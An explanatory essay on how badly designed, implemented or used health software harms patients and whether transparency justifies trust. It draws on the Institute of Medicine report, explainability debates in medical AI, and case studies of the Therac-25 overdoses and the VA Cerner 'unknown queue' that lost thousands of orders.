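# Transparency and trust in health technology: what is known about harm from badly designed, implemented or used systems

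## How health software can harm patients, and what transparency means

Health IT is the software and computer systems that hospitals, clinics and public-health agencies use to record, order, deliver and plan care. It includes the program a nurse uses to chart a temperature, the database a health service uses to list people to invite for cancer screening, and medical AI, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

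Hospitals adopted much of this software to make care safer. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Computers seemed to be part of the solution because they could warn doctors when two drugs interact, and a decade later Congress committed billions of dollars to electronic records. By then clinicians and researchers were also describing errors that the software had helped to cause, and in 2010 the government asked the Institute to investigate. *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), the Institute's report, found that software can create new hazards when people design, implement or use it poorly, and that nobody knew how many patients it had harmed. The committee thought this was partly because contracts and fear of liability discouraged hospitals from describing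 faults publicly. Many regulators, clinicians and patient groups now argue that openness about how these systems work and fail is what makes it reasonable to trust them.

### One order, from the screen to the patient

In an invented example, a hospital admits an elderly woman after a week of diarrhea. A blood test shows that she is low on potassium, which the heart needs to beat regularly. Her doctor reads the result in the electronic health record, the software that records a patient's notes, test results and medicines (hospitals in England call it an electronic patient record). The doctor then opens computerized order entry, the part of the record where clinicians order drugs, tests and referrals, and selects potassium chloride, a dose, a route and a rate.

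Decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert, a risk score or a recommendation about a patient. Before the order goes to the pharmacy, this software compares it with the rest of the record and may warn that the patient's kidneys clear potassium slowly. The doctor heeds the warning or clicks past it. The order then appears in the pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks and prepares it, and on the nurse's list of medicines due. The nurse scans the bar codes on the bag and the patient's wristband, then starts the drip. Some hours later the laboratory measures the patient's potassium again, and the new result goes into the record for the doctor on duty.

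The doctor has also ordered a stool test, which finds salmonella. Laboratories in many countries must report this infection to the authorities, so a copy of the result goes to a public-health information system. Such systems gather data on a whole population so that officials can spot outbreaks, trace contacts, run vaccination campaigns or call people for screening. Their failures can be harder to notice than failures in hospital records. In a hospital, a nurse may notice that something is wrong, but someone left out of a screening database gets no letter and usually doesn't know that one was due.

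Few hospitals run exactly the same health IT. The Institute of Medicine observed that makers, hospitals and users design, set up and use its components in their own ways, and that even two products from one maker can differ once each hospital has adapted them to its wards.

### Bad design, bad implementation, bad use

Bad design is a fault in the product as the maker ships it. The Institute of Medicine retells a published case, also about potassium, in which doctors could order the drug either as a drip, by length of time, or as an injection, by dose. The headings on the order form that told the two apart were hard to see. A field labelled "Total Volume" referred to the size of the drip bag, but a doctor could easily take it for the total amount the patient should receive. The doctor also typed a limit on the dose into a comment box, but the software could not act on comments. The patient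 received more potassium than the doctor intended, even though no code had malfunctioned.

Designs like this usually come from a poor grasp of clinical work. *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT*, by Magrabi, Ong and Coiera, mentions a record that showed weight in pounds to clinicians who think in kilograms. A clinician who reads a 20-kilogram child's weight as 44 kilograms would prescribe more than twice the right amount of a drug dosed by weight. Programming defects are design problems too, such as a flaw that files test results under the wrong patient only when the system handles large numbers of results.

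Bad implementation happens in the hospital, before and after go-live, the day staff start using a new system for real patients. Someone has to choose the settings, load the drug lists, connect the record to the laboratory and X-ray machines, test everything and train the staff. Singh, Ash and Sittig (2013), in *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*, give the example of a wrong setting that stops test results from reaching anyone. Magrabi and colleagues describe a child whose full-body X-ray images vanished on the way from the machine to the archive, so staff had to repeat the X-ray, exposing the child to radiation again. Some trouble at go-live is foreseeable even though nobody wants it. Zheng, Abraham and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of the Literature on Unintended Consequences*, therefore separate "unintended" from "unanticipated". A new record often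 slows clinicians down for a while, so a hospital that books a full clinic that week is responsible for the delays.

Bad use means applying working software to patients or tasks it was not designed for. A risk calculator based on adult patients may well produce a score for a child too. A prescriber may assume that the system will warn of a dangerous drug combination when it runs no such check. Staff also work around software to get through a shift. The Institute of Medicine mentions staff fastening a patient's bar code to the bed, so that the scanner confirms the bed rather than the patient.

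Who is responsible for the potassium order depends on where we draw these lines. A representative of a record-system maker told the Institute's committee that a user error occurs when a person acts against the software's documentation. By that definition, the doctor made the error and the maker did nothing wrong. The committee objected that this approach leads to more training for one doctor while the same field stays on the same screen in every other hospital that bought the product. The maker's view has some merit when people ignore clear instructions, since no designer can foresee everything users will do. It is much weaker when a competent doctor can read a label in two ways.

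### The information value chain

A confusing label in health software can injure a patient by changing a decision about their care. *Assessing Technology Success and Failure* (Coiera, 2019) describes how software affects patients in five steps, called the information value chain. A user interacts with the system, receives information from it, and changes a decision because of that information. The decision then changes the patient's care, and the change in care affects the patient's outcome. Most of what enters the chain doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a doctor may read a page of results, find one that matters, and change a drug because of it, but the patient may do no better or worse.

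Coiera quantifies the steps using expected utility, which is the probability of an event times its utility (e = p × u). Utility is a figure between 0 and 1 for how much a patient values an outcome. In Coiera's illustration, a genetic test helps a clinician choose between two drugs. Treatment has a utility of 0.9 with the test result and 0.1 without it, but the clinician finds the result in the record only four times in ten. The expected utility is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A screen that always showed the result would raise it to 0.9. The difference of 0.48 is the expected utility lost because the result is hard to find, and this loss can occur without anyone noticing an error.

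Faults pass down the same chain, and people or software can catch them at each step. The potassium case, which later involved a second doctor, shows how one fault got through.

| Step | What went wrong | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The first doctor probably misread the form, and typed the limit into a comment box | A form with a field for the limit |
| Information received | The nurse misread or missed the comment; the second doctor saw an old blood result and a medication list that left out drips | One screen with current drips and the latest result |
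| Decision | The second doctor ordered more potassium | An alert that adds up all potassium on order, or a word from the first doctor |
| Care | The patient received too much | A question from the pharmacist or the nurse |
| Outcome | Potassium in the blood rose to a dangerous level | An early repeat blood test, which limits the injury |

Before ordering, the second doctor checked the notes, the medication list and the laboratory reports, but the list and the reports came through the same software that had misled the first doctor. Having several checks in a hospital protects patients less when the checks rely on the same software. Suppose a confusing form produces 20 wrong orders in a thousand, a pharmacist catches nine in ten of them, and a nurse catches half of the rest. One wrong order reaches a patient. If the pharmacist and the nurse both take the dose from the same confusing field,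 neither has another source to check it against, and all 20 can reach patients.

Coiera warns against assuming that a good result at one step carries over to the next, and the same caution applies to bad results. A misleading screen found in testing is a hazard, but it may not have injured anyone. Death rates can also stay unchanged despite many errors if nurses notice and stop them. The systematic review summarized in *Problems with health information technology and their effects on care delivery* (2018), an entry in AHRQ PSNet, a US government digest of patient-safety research, uses the chain as its framework.

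### People and workflow as part of the system

One link in the potassium case had nothing to do with a screen: the first doctor never told the second that a drip was already running. Researchers who study such failures therefore treat the people, their routines and their employer as parts of the system, along with the software. They call this a sociotechnical view. In 2010 Sittig and Singh, in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, set out eight dimensions of it:

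- hardware and software
- clinical content, meaning the text, numbers and images in the application
- the human–computer interface, which is whatever users can see, touch or hear
- people, from developers to patients
- workflow and communication
- the organization's own policies, procedures and culture
- external rules and regulations
- measurement and monitoring, which means checking what the system does once it is in use

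The dimensions depend on one another, and Sittig and Singh do not rank them. In the potassium case, the labels belong to the interface and the missing handover to communication. Monitoring may also apply, since a hospital that counted how often doctors typed doses into comment boxes would have had a warning. US hospitals can now check themselves against safety guides that grew out of this model. *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience* (Sittig, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025) updates these guides.

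On this view, a record system is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. It can injure people even when every component meets its specification, because the specification may be wrong or the parts may fit together badly. Safety can also decline over time. The Institute of Medicine noted that staff follow the official procedure most closely when a system is new, then develop shortcuts as they discover what slows them down. These shortcuts are often sensible and sometimes the only way to finish the work, but they suit everyday situations and can be dangerous in rare ones. If a patient is harmed, an investigator can easily blame one nurse for breaking a rule that everybody had been breaking for months.

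### Error, near miss, harm and contribution

The World Health Organization, as quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, defines an error as failing to complete a planned action as intended or using a wrong plan. Doing nothing can also be an error, as when nobody follows up an abnormal test. Singh and colleagues define errors in electronic records from the user's perspective, counting one whenever the record is unavailable, malfunctions, or loses or garbles data, or when someone uses it incorrectly.

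Harm is injury, worsening illness or death of a patient to which care, or its absence, contributed. A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, on emergency care for children, uses the term only for incidents that never reached the patient, and calls those that reached the patient but did no damage "no harm incidents". *Improving Risk Management by Learning from Adverse Events*, on a vaccination campaign in Verona, also includes errors that reached someone without consequence. If a patient takes the wrong pill and is unharmed, the error is a near miss under the Verona definition but a no harm incident under the other, so counts of near misses from different studies may not be comparable.

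A contributing factor makes an event more likely, or its effects worse, but other things also have to go wrong. Investigators find such factors in the patient's condition, the skill and tiredness of staff, teamwork, training, equipment and management. Saying that the software *caused* an injury is a stronger claim. It suggests that the injury would not have happened without the software's fault, and that the inquiry can stop there. The Institute of Medicine was wary of stopping an inquiry in this way. Investigators can trace the excess potassium back to the second order, the second order to an old result on the screen, and the old result to a decision about what the screen should show. The point at which they stop is arbitrary, and they tend to stop at a person.

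It can also be impossible to tell whether software caused a particular death. Suppose that a lost message delays treatment and that the delay raises the risk of death from 20 in 100 to 30 in 100. Ten more patients die in every hundred, but examining a single death cannot show whether that patient was one of the ten. The severity scale in the children's study avoids this problem by using the phrase "contributed to or resulted in". But "contributed to" can be applied too easily, because software is involved in almost everything that happens in a modern hospital. Calling software a contributing factor requires some reason to think that a different screen, setting or warning would have made the harm less likely.

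### Four kinds of transparency

People who call for transparency in health IT may want any of several things, which come from different hands and reach different readers.

Product documentation is what a maker writes down about a system's purpose, data, testing, performance, limits and known faults. Its readers are mostly the hospitals that buy the system. For the potassium system, it would have been useful to state that drips do not appear in the medication list. The most demanding form of documentation is a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The Institute of Medicine wanted safety cases to include evidence from clinicians treating real patients, and remarked that makers and hospitals seldom produced such cases. Under the maker's definition of user error, however, users become answerable for each limit the maker documents.

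An explanation is information shown with a single output about why the system produced it. For example, an alert might read "high risk: potassium drip running since 2 p.m., poor kidney function". Documentation describes how a system behaves in general, and a system can have one without the other. A sepsis model may come with thorough test results but give no reasons for its scores, while another may give a plausible reason for every score even though nobody has published how often its scores are wrong.

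Disclosure means telling patients that a system was used in their care, or that it failed and may have harmed them. The first may take a line on a consent form, while the second requires a difficult meeting. Many patients can now read their own notes online, which Sittig, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Current challenges in health information technology–related patient safety*, call a new level of transparency. This access falls short of disclosure because patients who read a wrong dose in their notes may not notice the error.

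Openness about incidents means that hospitals and makers share what went wrong with others who could meet the same fault. They draw on incident reports, which are accounts of errors, malfunctions or injuries that staff, makers or patients send to a hospital, regulator or safety body. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine reported that software licenses almost always included nondisclosure clauses. "Hold harmless" clauses could also leave the user liable for a fault in the product, so a hospital that spoke up might provide evidence against itself. Researchers who had compared the error rates of several prescribing systems could not publish which rate belonged to which product. Fear of blame also discourages reporting within hospitals, since the people who know most about an accident are often those who could lose their jobs over it. Sittig and colleagues proposed a mandatory, blame-free reporting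 system with expert investigators, modeled on the one that requires airlines to report near misses such as aborted landings.

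## The argument that trust should rest on transparency

People who call for documentation, explanations, disclosure and openness about incidents usually do so because clinicians and patients depend on software they cannot inspect. They propose letting others inspect the software and publish what they find, so that users can decide how far to rely on each system. This approach depends on several assumptions, any of which can fail.

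### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude or habit of the person who relies on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing relied on. A nurse who gives the dose on the screen without checking it trusts the record system, and the system's trustworthiness depends on how often the dose is right. A ward can trust a bad system because nobody has noticed its mistakes, or distrust a good one because an earlier version raised false alarms all night. Trust is warranted when people rely on a system as much as its reliability justifies. A campaign that only increases staff trust in a system will harm patients if the system is worse than staff think.

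Goisauf (2025) points out in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* that writers on medical AI often use the two words interchangeably. Goisauf draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trusting people means depending on their goodwill as well as their competence. Software has no goodwill, so a hospital that trusts a record system is partly trusting the people behind it, for example to disclose the faults they find. Goisauf also reports on a 2022 workshop in Berlin where fourteen academics similarly thought that people judge tools by whether they work, and that trust is ultimately about people. Published test results help people judge whether a tool works, while a maker's record of announcing its own faults helps them judge whether the people behind it deserve trust.

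Transparency cannot remove the need for trust, because ward staff will not retest the software before giving a drug. At best, it lets them trust independent testers instead of the manufacturer's sales staff.

### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. Makers know things about a system that its users do not.
2. If people record these facts and share them, others can check the system.
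3. The checks find faults.
4. Makers and hospitals fix the faults, or buyers avoid the product.
5. Users learn how reliable the system is and rely on it to that extent.

In 2012 an Institute of Medicine committee described transparency as developing, identifying and sharing evidence on risks to patients, and thought that buyers needed this evidence to choose the right product. According to the Institute of Medicine, the researchers who could not name the prescribing systems they studied found 466 errors in 3,850 computer-generated prescriptions, with error rates from 5.1 percent in the best system to 37.5 percent in the worst. At those rates, a clinic that writes 10,000 prescriptions a year would make 510 errors with one product and 3,750 with the other. Some of the gap may reflect the clinics rather than the software, and not every error hurts a patient, but a buyer would still want to know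 which product had which error rate.

The first assumption is that somebody knows the relevant facts. The committee found fewer reports of errors than it had expected, and suspected that staff often didn't recognize the software's part in an accident. The maker may also not know how its order form works in a hospital that loaded its own drug list. So a company that shares everything it knows can still be sharing very little, which is why "developing" evidence belongs in the definition.

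Evidence-based health informatics, a movement that grew out of a 2003 workshop in Innsbruck, is mostly about producing this missing evidence. Rigby, Ammenwerth and colleagues (2011) compared health software with drugs in *Health Informatics 3.0 and other Increasingly Dispersed Technologies Require Even Greater Trust*. A drug company must finish its trials before it sells a drug, and must then watch for side effects. With few exceptions, a software maker could sell a record system without showing what it did to patients, and could keep changing it afterwards. To clinicians, the system was a "black box" whose workings they could not see. Rigby and colleagues concluded that clinicians and patients should use only technology whose current version has been proven trustworthy in practice.

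Taken strictly, this rule would hold up a great many useful updates. In *The Need for Evidence in Health Informatics*, Rigby and Ammenwerth warned of "paralysis by analysis", but they thought health services were a long way from it. Evaluations made up about 1 percent of medical informatics papers in 2000. Tony Blair, then prime minister, decided to introduce electronic records across the whole National Health Service in England at a meeting that lasted under two hours and included no specialists in health software. Rigby and Ammenwerth also noted that evaluations go undone or unpublished because officials don't want to publicise disappointing results from systems they argued for, and makers want to protect their products.

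The second assumption is that people who know about problems are free to share them and have a reason to. The Institute's committee called restrictions on sharing the most critical barrier to patient safety and transparency, though it acknowledged that there was little evidence of how much contract clauses stopped people from sharing. It proposed that the government publish a list of makers whose contracts let customers share details such as screenshots, hoping that buyers would prefer those makers.

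Sharing is only useful if others have the skill, money and access to check the system, and if their results hold elsewhere. The committee wanted researchers to be able to examine both test versions and the software as hospitals had installed it. The Institute of Medicine also described a case in which sharing information seems to have helped on a small scale. Deaths rose in a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh after it introduced a commercial order-entry system. A unit in Seattle that was about to install the same product sent researchers to find out why. They learned that Pittsburgh had no ready-made sets of orders for critical care, and that doctors could not enter orders for a child who was still on the way to the hospital. Seattle's staff wrote order sets in advance, and deaths there did not rise significantly. The two hospitals differed in other ways too, so the visit may not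 fully explain the difference in deaths. It also took months of correspondence, which few hospitals could manage, and this is a reason to publish such findings rather than leave each hospital to collect them.

It is less clear that people will act on the faults that checks uncover. A hospital that has spent years adapting a record system can't easily drop it, often only the maker can maintain it, and another product may be no safer. The committee described these obstacles itself, but they weaken its market argument, because a buyer who can't easily switch has little influence over the seller. Its fallback was for the US health secretary to direct the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, to regulate electronic records if makers did not improve enough. One member of the committee wanted this to happen at once. Participants in a recent European forum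 on AI in health similarly concluded that weak institutions were a bigger obstacle than the technology, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*.

The last assumption is that doctors will remember what they read when they need it. A doctor who reads that a risk score does badly in pregnant patients has to remember this on a night shift, when a pregnant patient's score looks reassuring. The doctor may forget the warning even if the document was honest and readable.

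### What clinicians, patients and regulators need to know

The World Health Organization (WHO) has applied the argument to medical AI. Its expert group made transparency part of one of six ethical principles in guidance first issued in 2021. In the version published by ITU (2022), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the group asks for information about a system's assumptions and limits, the collection and labelling of its data, and the development of the model. It says publication should begin before the system is used and continue after approval. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (WHO, 2024) extended the guidance to large multi-modal models, which can process and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. In it, WHO asked governments to require independent audits of widely used models after release and to have the results published.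 In September 2026 WHO (2026) added recommendations on the ethical review of health research that involves AI.

Other bodies largely agree. Digital Watch's *WHO outlines opportunities and risks of AI in health policy* reports that, according to a WHO discussion paper, existing health policymaking tools and AI governance frameworks already converge on transparency, among other things. But agreement among guideline writers doesn't show that transparency protects patients, and what transparency requires differs a good deal from one reader to another.

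Clinicians mainly need to know when to override a tool, and a description of where it fails is more useful for that than its average accuracy. Suppose a tool and a doctor each judge whether 1,000 patients have a disease. The tool is right about 900 of them and the doctor about 850, and they disagree about 150. Among those 150, the tool is right 100 times and the doctor 50 times, so a doctor who knows only the averages should always defer to the tool, and will get 900 right. Now suppose that 45 of the 50 patients whom the tool got wrong and the doctor got right were on dialysis, and that none of the other 100 patients they disagreed about were. A doctor who knew that the tool does badly with dialysis patients could overrule it for them alone and get 945 right. Clinicians also have a personal interest in knowing where a tool fails. Rigby and Ammenwerth point out that health professionals who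 harm a patient by using a system may face discipline, up to losing their license, even if their employer provided the system.

Patients need information for consent and for redress. WHO's expert group wanted informed consent to cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis and treatment, and said that nobody should lose essential care by refusing. WHO's case study *Informed consent during clinical care* (2021) advises physicians to be open about a tool's weaknesses, such as bias. Asking for consent makes most sense when a tool is optional. When patients have no alternative, as with a hospital's only record system, they can hardly refuse, so asking for consent does little more than notify them.

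Patients and families can seek redress only if they learn that something went wrong. System logs can show who saw which screen and when, but a family that doesn't suspect the software has no reason to ask for them. There is also some conflict between openness for learning and openness for accountability. The Institute of Medicine wanted incident reports to be used only for learning, not to hold anyone to account, and wanted reporters' identities protected, but an injured patient may want someone held to account.

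Regulators need test results before approval and reports of problems afterwards. They can also demand documents that a maker would never show a competitor, so a regulator could be well informed while the public knows almost nothing. The Institute's committee wanted more information made public. It recommended a public register of products, so that when a fault appears in one hospital, officials can find the others that run the same software. It also recommended an independent federal body, like the one for transport accidents, to investigate deaths and injuries and publish its findings. US and European rules now require makers to disclose some facts about their products.

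### Objections and replies

In the 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that societies worry too much about declining trust and too little about whether institutions deserve it. O'Neill also argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that an organization can publish a great deal and still deceive people. Publishing many documents may leave readers more confused, because information helps only those who can find it, understand it and judge whether it is true. People who know a report will become public may also write it too blandly to be informative.

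Defenders of transparency can accept nearly all of this. Their argument requires only that someone competent reads the technical files and gives patients and clinicians a verdict they can use. The Institute of Medicine had this in mind when it asked for public comparisons of users' experiences with different products, similar to a consumer guide. Its successor, the National Academy of Medicine, followed up with *Metrics for Comparing User Experiences in Health IT*. But this reply works only if someone pays the competent readers; otherwise, O'Neill's objection stands and publication changes very little.

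Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, objects to the narrower demand that medical AI be able to explain its outputs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. They had good reason to use both because patients got better, whereas medical theories have often been plausible but wrong. London therefore thinks that hospitals should prefer a tool with proven accuracy to a less accurate one that people can interpret, and that choosing the less accurate tool could lead to deaths. WHO's expert group also recognized a possible trade-off between accuracy and explanation, but did not say which should take priority.

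London's argument does not weaken the case for documentation, since makers must record and share proof of accuracy too. It is a serious objection to requiring explanations, but accuracy tests can miss one kind of error. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a model that learned from hospital data that patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. A test against past records would have scored the model as accurate, since those records would contain the same pattern. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules. London could answer that a proper trial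 would also have exposed it, which is probably right, but patients in the trial would have borne the risk.

Some models have rules that people can read, while others are unreadable and rely on a second program to produce explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* that these produced explanations often mislead. A common example is a heat map, which colors the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume that the model found signs of pneumonia there, when it may have responded to the edge of the heart or to a texture that comes from the X-ray machine. The map doesn't show why that area mattered, so the doctor supplies a reason, usually one that favors the model. The explanation is also an approximation with errors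 of its own. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing on different groups of patients, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults. Their argument is a good reason to treat explanations separately from other kinds of transparency. Whether explanations mislead clinicians at work has to be tested by experiment.

Some people fear that openness will lower trust in good tools. If one maker publishes 40 faults in its product and a rival publishes none, a nervous buyer may choose the rival, whose product could easily be worse. Patients might refuse a tool if they learn that it misses one cancer in twenty but not that doctors miss more. These risks are real, and the best response is to change what people publish. If every maker must report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions, as the Institute's committee proposed, reporting them no longer makes one company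 stand out. An error rate is also much more informative beside the rate for the alternative. Goisauf cautions, from research on public attitudes to technologies such as nuclear power, that telling people more does not automatically make them trust more. The argument for transparency can still hold, because it aims at trust that fits the facts, which will sometimes mean less trust. Rigby and colleagues also expected suspicion to grow if failures came as a surprise, so secrecy may only delay the loss of trust.

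A related worry is that staff will stop reporting errors if their reports become public. The committee therefore proposed requiring makers to report, but making reports from clinicians and other users voluntary, confidential and free of punishment. The public would see verified reports with nothing to identify the user. Most reporting systems in other countries and industries already work roughly this way. Removing names may not protect staff in a small hospital, where everyone knows who was on duty. Confidentiality also does not solve the larger problem that most harmful events go unreported, even where hospitals encourage reporting.

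### Four claims that evidence can test

Much of this dispute is about facts. The argument for transparency includes at least four claims that evidence could support or undermine, and some may be true even if others are not.

1. **Hidden facts contributed to harm.** Investigations should turn up cases in which a maker, hospital or agency knew of a weakness, or could easily have found it, and patients suffered because others did not know. If staff usually knew about the fault and carried on, openness would have done little for those patients.
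2. **Makers document what matters.** The documents should state on whom the maker tested a system, how often it is wrong and where it is known to fail. Anyone can compare them with independent tests of the same product.
3. **Users act on the information.** Buyers should reject or repair products with documented faults, and clinicians should override a tool more often where its documents say it is weak. Counting how many people open a document is a poor substitute for watching what they do next.
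4. **Openness improves trust, or its fit to reliability.** These need separate measurements. A survey may find that patients feel more confident after reading a leaflet about an AI tool, but only a study that also varies how good the tool is can show whether their confidence is warranted.

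## Investigations of single failures in hospital record systems

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a cancer-treatment machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive radiation overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Earlier models had physical locks that blocked a dangerous beam, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software to do this. In March 1986, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator quickly corrected a typing mistake on the treatment screen, and the machine delivered roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. The hospital's physicist recalled them saying that the machine could not overdose a patient and that AECL knew of no other accidents, although hospitals in Ontario and Washington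 State had already contacted the company about injuries to patients. The Texas hospital put the machine back into use in April and overdosed a second patient within days. Its physicist and operator then worked out how to trigger the fault. They would probably have kept the machine switched off if they had heard in March about the earlier injuries.

### The unknown queue

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest hospital system, hired the software company Cerner in 2018 to replace its decades-old electronic record. Cerner knew about a hazard in the new system before the VA did. On October 24, 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to use the system. Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022. A month later, *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report from the VA's internal watchdog,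 its Office of Inspector General, explained how the system had lost thousands of orders.

A doctor who ordered a scan, a test or a follow-up appointment had to choose its location from a drop-down list. Cerner had to match each type of order to the locations that could carry it out, but the list showed every location in the hospital, including those with no match for the order. An order reached the right clinic only if the doctor picked a matched location. Otherwise, the system accepted the signature, made it look as though the order had gone through, and put it in a holding list called the unknown queue. No alert appeared, and the clinic didn't know to call the patient. One VA leader compared this to a post office stuffing undeliverable mail behind a bush. Hospital staff could not open the queue. To clear it, they needed a daily report from a Cerner employee, and then had to cancel each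 order and enter it again with a different location.

Cerner built the queue to catch orders that the system could not deliver. VA OIG's inspectors called it a "dysfunction" in their draft but accepted in the final version that it worked as intended. They still held that its design had injured patients. The fault resembles the one in the potassium order form, but the doctor in Spokane had even less chance of noticing the problem, because the new system accepted invalid orders that the old VA system would not have let anyone sign.

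Between go-live and June 2021, the system failed to deliver 11,043 orders, of which 8,531 were for radiology, mostly X-rays, and 2,512 were for other services. Clinicians then reviewed 1,286 orders from 273 doctors and other providers and found that the delays had caused 149 adverse events. They rated 2 of these as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor.

VA defines major harm as a permanent loss of function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or a hospital stay. Moderate harm means a longer stay or a higher level of care. Minor harm means none of these and no injury, so many people would call the 95 minor cases near misses, or events without harm. But the label can also be too mild. In one minor case, a doctor ordered an appointment in March 2021 for education and treatment for a patient with uncontrolled diabetes. The appointment took place 14 months later, after a second order. By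 then a new doctor had diagnosed chronic kidney disease resulting from the diabetes. Nobody can tell whether an earlier appointment would have prevented the kidney disease.

In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist saw a homeless veteran with depression who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up in four weeks, but the order went into the queue and the appointment did not take place. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line from a park, with a razor and a plan to use it, and was soon in a psychiatric ward. The appointment would have been two weeks before that call, so its absence is a plausible contributing factor, though a psychiatrist might have missed the danger again.

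About 12 percent of the reviewed orders led to an adverse event. Applying that rate to all 11,043 orders would give about 1,300 events, but this estimate is unreliable because VA OIG does not indicate that the reviewed orders were a random sample, and the harm from a missed X-ray may differ from the harm from a missed psychiatric appointment. A single patient could also have several lost orders (one had 29), so there may have been fewer than 149 patients. The inspectors did not verify the department's data.

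### Who knew, and when

| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| From 2014 | Cerner's customers describe trouble with the queue on the company's user forum |
| January 2020 | By Cerner's account, a VA leader approves the use of the queue |
| October 24, 2020 | The Spokane hospital goes live |
| October 28, 2020 | A radiology technician reports lost orders, after patients ask about scans that nobody has scheduled |
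| October 29, 2020 | Cerner's support staff look into it and find more than 2,000 lost orders |
| May–June 2021 | VA sends a safety team to Spokane and starts reviewing patients for harm; a VA leader suggests removing unmatched locations from the list |
| September 2021 | Cerner removes them |
| November 2021 | Deputy Secretary Donald Remy testifies to Congress without mentioning harm to patients, and later that month receives an account of the harm from the queue |
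| December 2021 | Remy forwards the account to the head of the records program |
| February–March 2022 | Cerner adds an alert for doctors; VA staff can now list the queue's contents themselves |
| April 2022 | The head of the program tells Congress of having no belief that there is evidence of harm to any patient |
| June 23, 2022 | The head of the program tells VA OIG that the queue holds 28 orders on average; that morning VA OIG had counted 522 |

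This record is clearest about what Cerner knew. One of the company's leaders told VA OIG that every client has the queue and that clients "monitor and work through" it. A vice president whom Cerner had put forward as its expert knew of no occasion when the company had told VA's records office about the queue before go-live. Cerner's leaders gave no reason when asked why it had not done so. If the people preparing the Spokane hospital had been given a page of product documentation about the queue, they could have assigned someone to check it from the first day. Better still, they could have insisted on a list without unmatched locations, which Cerner delivered within about three months once VA had asked for it.

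An earlier warning might not have prevented most of the lost orders, however. If the total includes the 2,000 or so that Cerner's staff found in October 2020, some 9,000 others were lost after people at the hospital and the company had discovered the queue. The diabetes order dates from March 2021, and an order for compression stockings for a patient with swollen legs dates from December 2020. Someone already knew by then that the system mislaid orders, but the doctors who signed these two could not see it happening. An alert or a shorter list would probably have protected these patients better than a warning in a manual.

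VA's leaders knew about harm for months without acknowledging it publicly. Before the hearing on November 2, 2021, staff had prepared a document for Remy that listed 2 major, 21 moderate and 185 mild harms from the new system as a whole. Disclosing these harms at the hearing would have come too late for the patients in Spokane, but it could have mattered to the hospitals next in line and to the members of Congress deciding how fast the rollout should go.

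### The department's objections

Remy accepted the inspectors' two recommendations but wrote that their draft contained "material errors or omissions". Their most basic disagreement was about who had made the mistake. Remy attributed most unfilled orders to human error, such as mistyped data, and described the queue as a failsafe that staff had neglected for six weeks. VA OIG replied that the staff in question could not open the queue and had received no sign that an order had failed. Remy, writing for the customer, defined user error as the maker did, but staff could hardly have neglected a queue they did not know existed.

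Remy also wrote that VA and Cerner had developed the queue together, citing minutes from January 2020 and a Cerner workshop in Kansas City that VA staff attended. The leader who had supposedly approved the queue and that leader's supervisor both told the inspectors they had not known about it before go-live. When the inspectors asked for the email recording the approval, the department's records office could not produce it. Perhaps somebody did mention the queue in a workshop, among hundreds of other settings. The inspectors' conclusion that VA had received no *actionable* information allows for this. But mentioning a feature in a meeting does not tell a hospital that someone must check a list every day or patients will miss their appointments.

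Remy also argued that the 8,531 radiology orders were mistaken entries for walk-in patients and did not belong in the count of unfilled orders. VA OIG answered that staff had to deal with each one to make sure the patient received care. Remy is probably right that 11,043 undelivered orders do not mean 11,043 missed scans and visits. But the first report of lost orders came from a radiology technician whose patients were waiting for scans, so at least some of the radiology orders were real requests.

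The two sides also disagreed about whether the problem was over. Remy reported that Spokane's queue held an average of 28 orders in May 2022, down from 1,221 in December 2020, and 5 on the day of the June meeting. VA OIG's figure of 522 came from six medical centers. Both can be right, because the hospital most affected had learned to check its queue while others had not. Hospital leaders in the region told VA they wanted to keep the queue because it caught orders that might otherwise disappear. The inspectors thought VA had given the leaders a false choice between the queue as it was and no queue.

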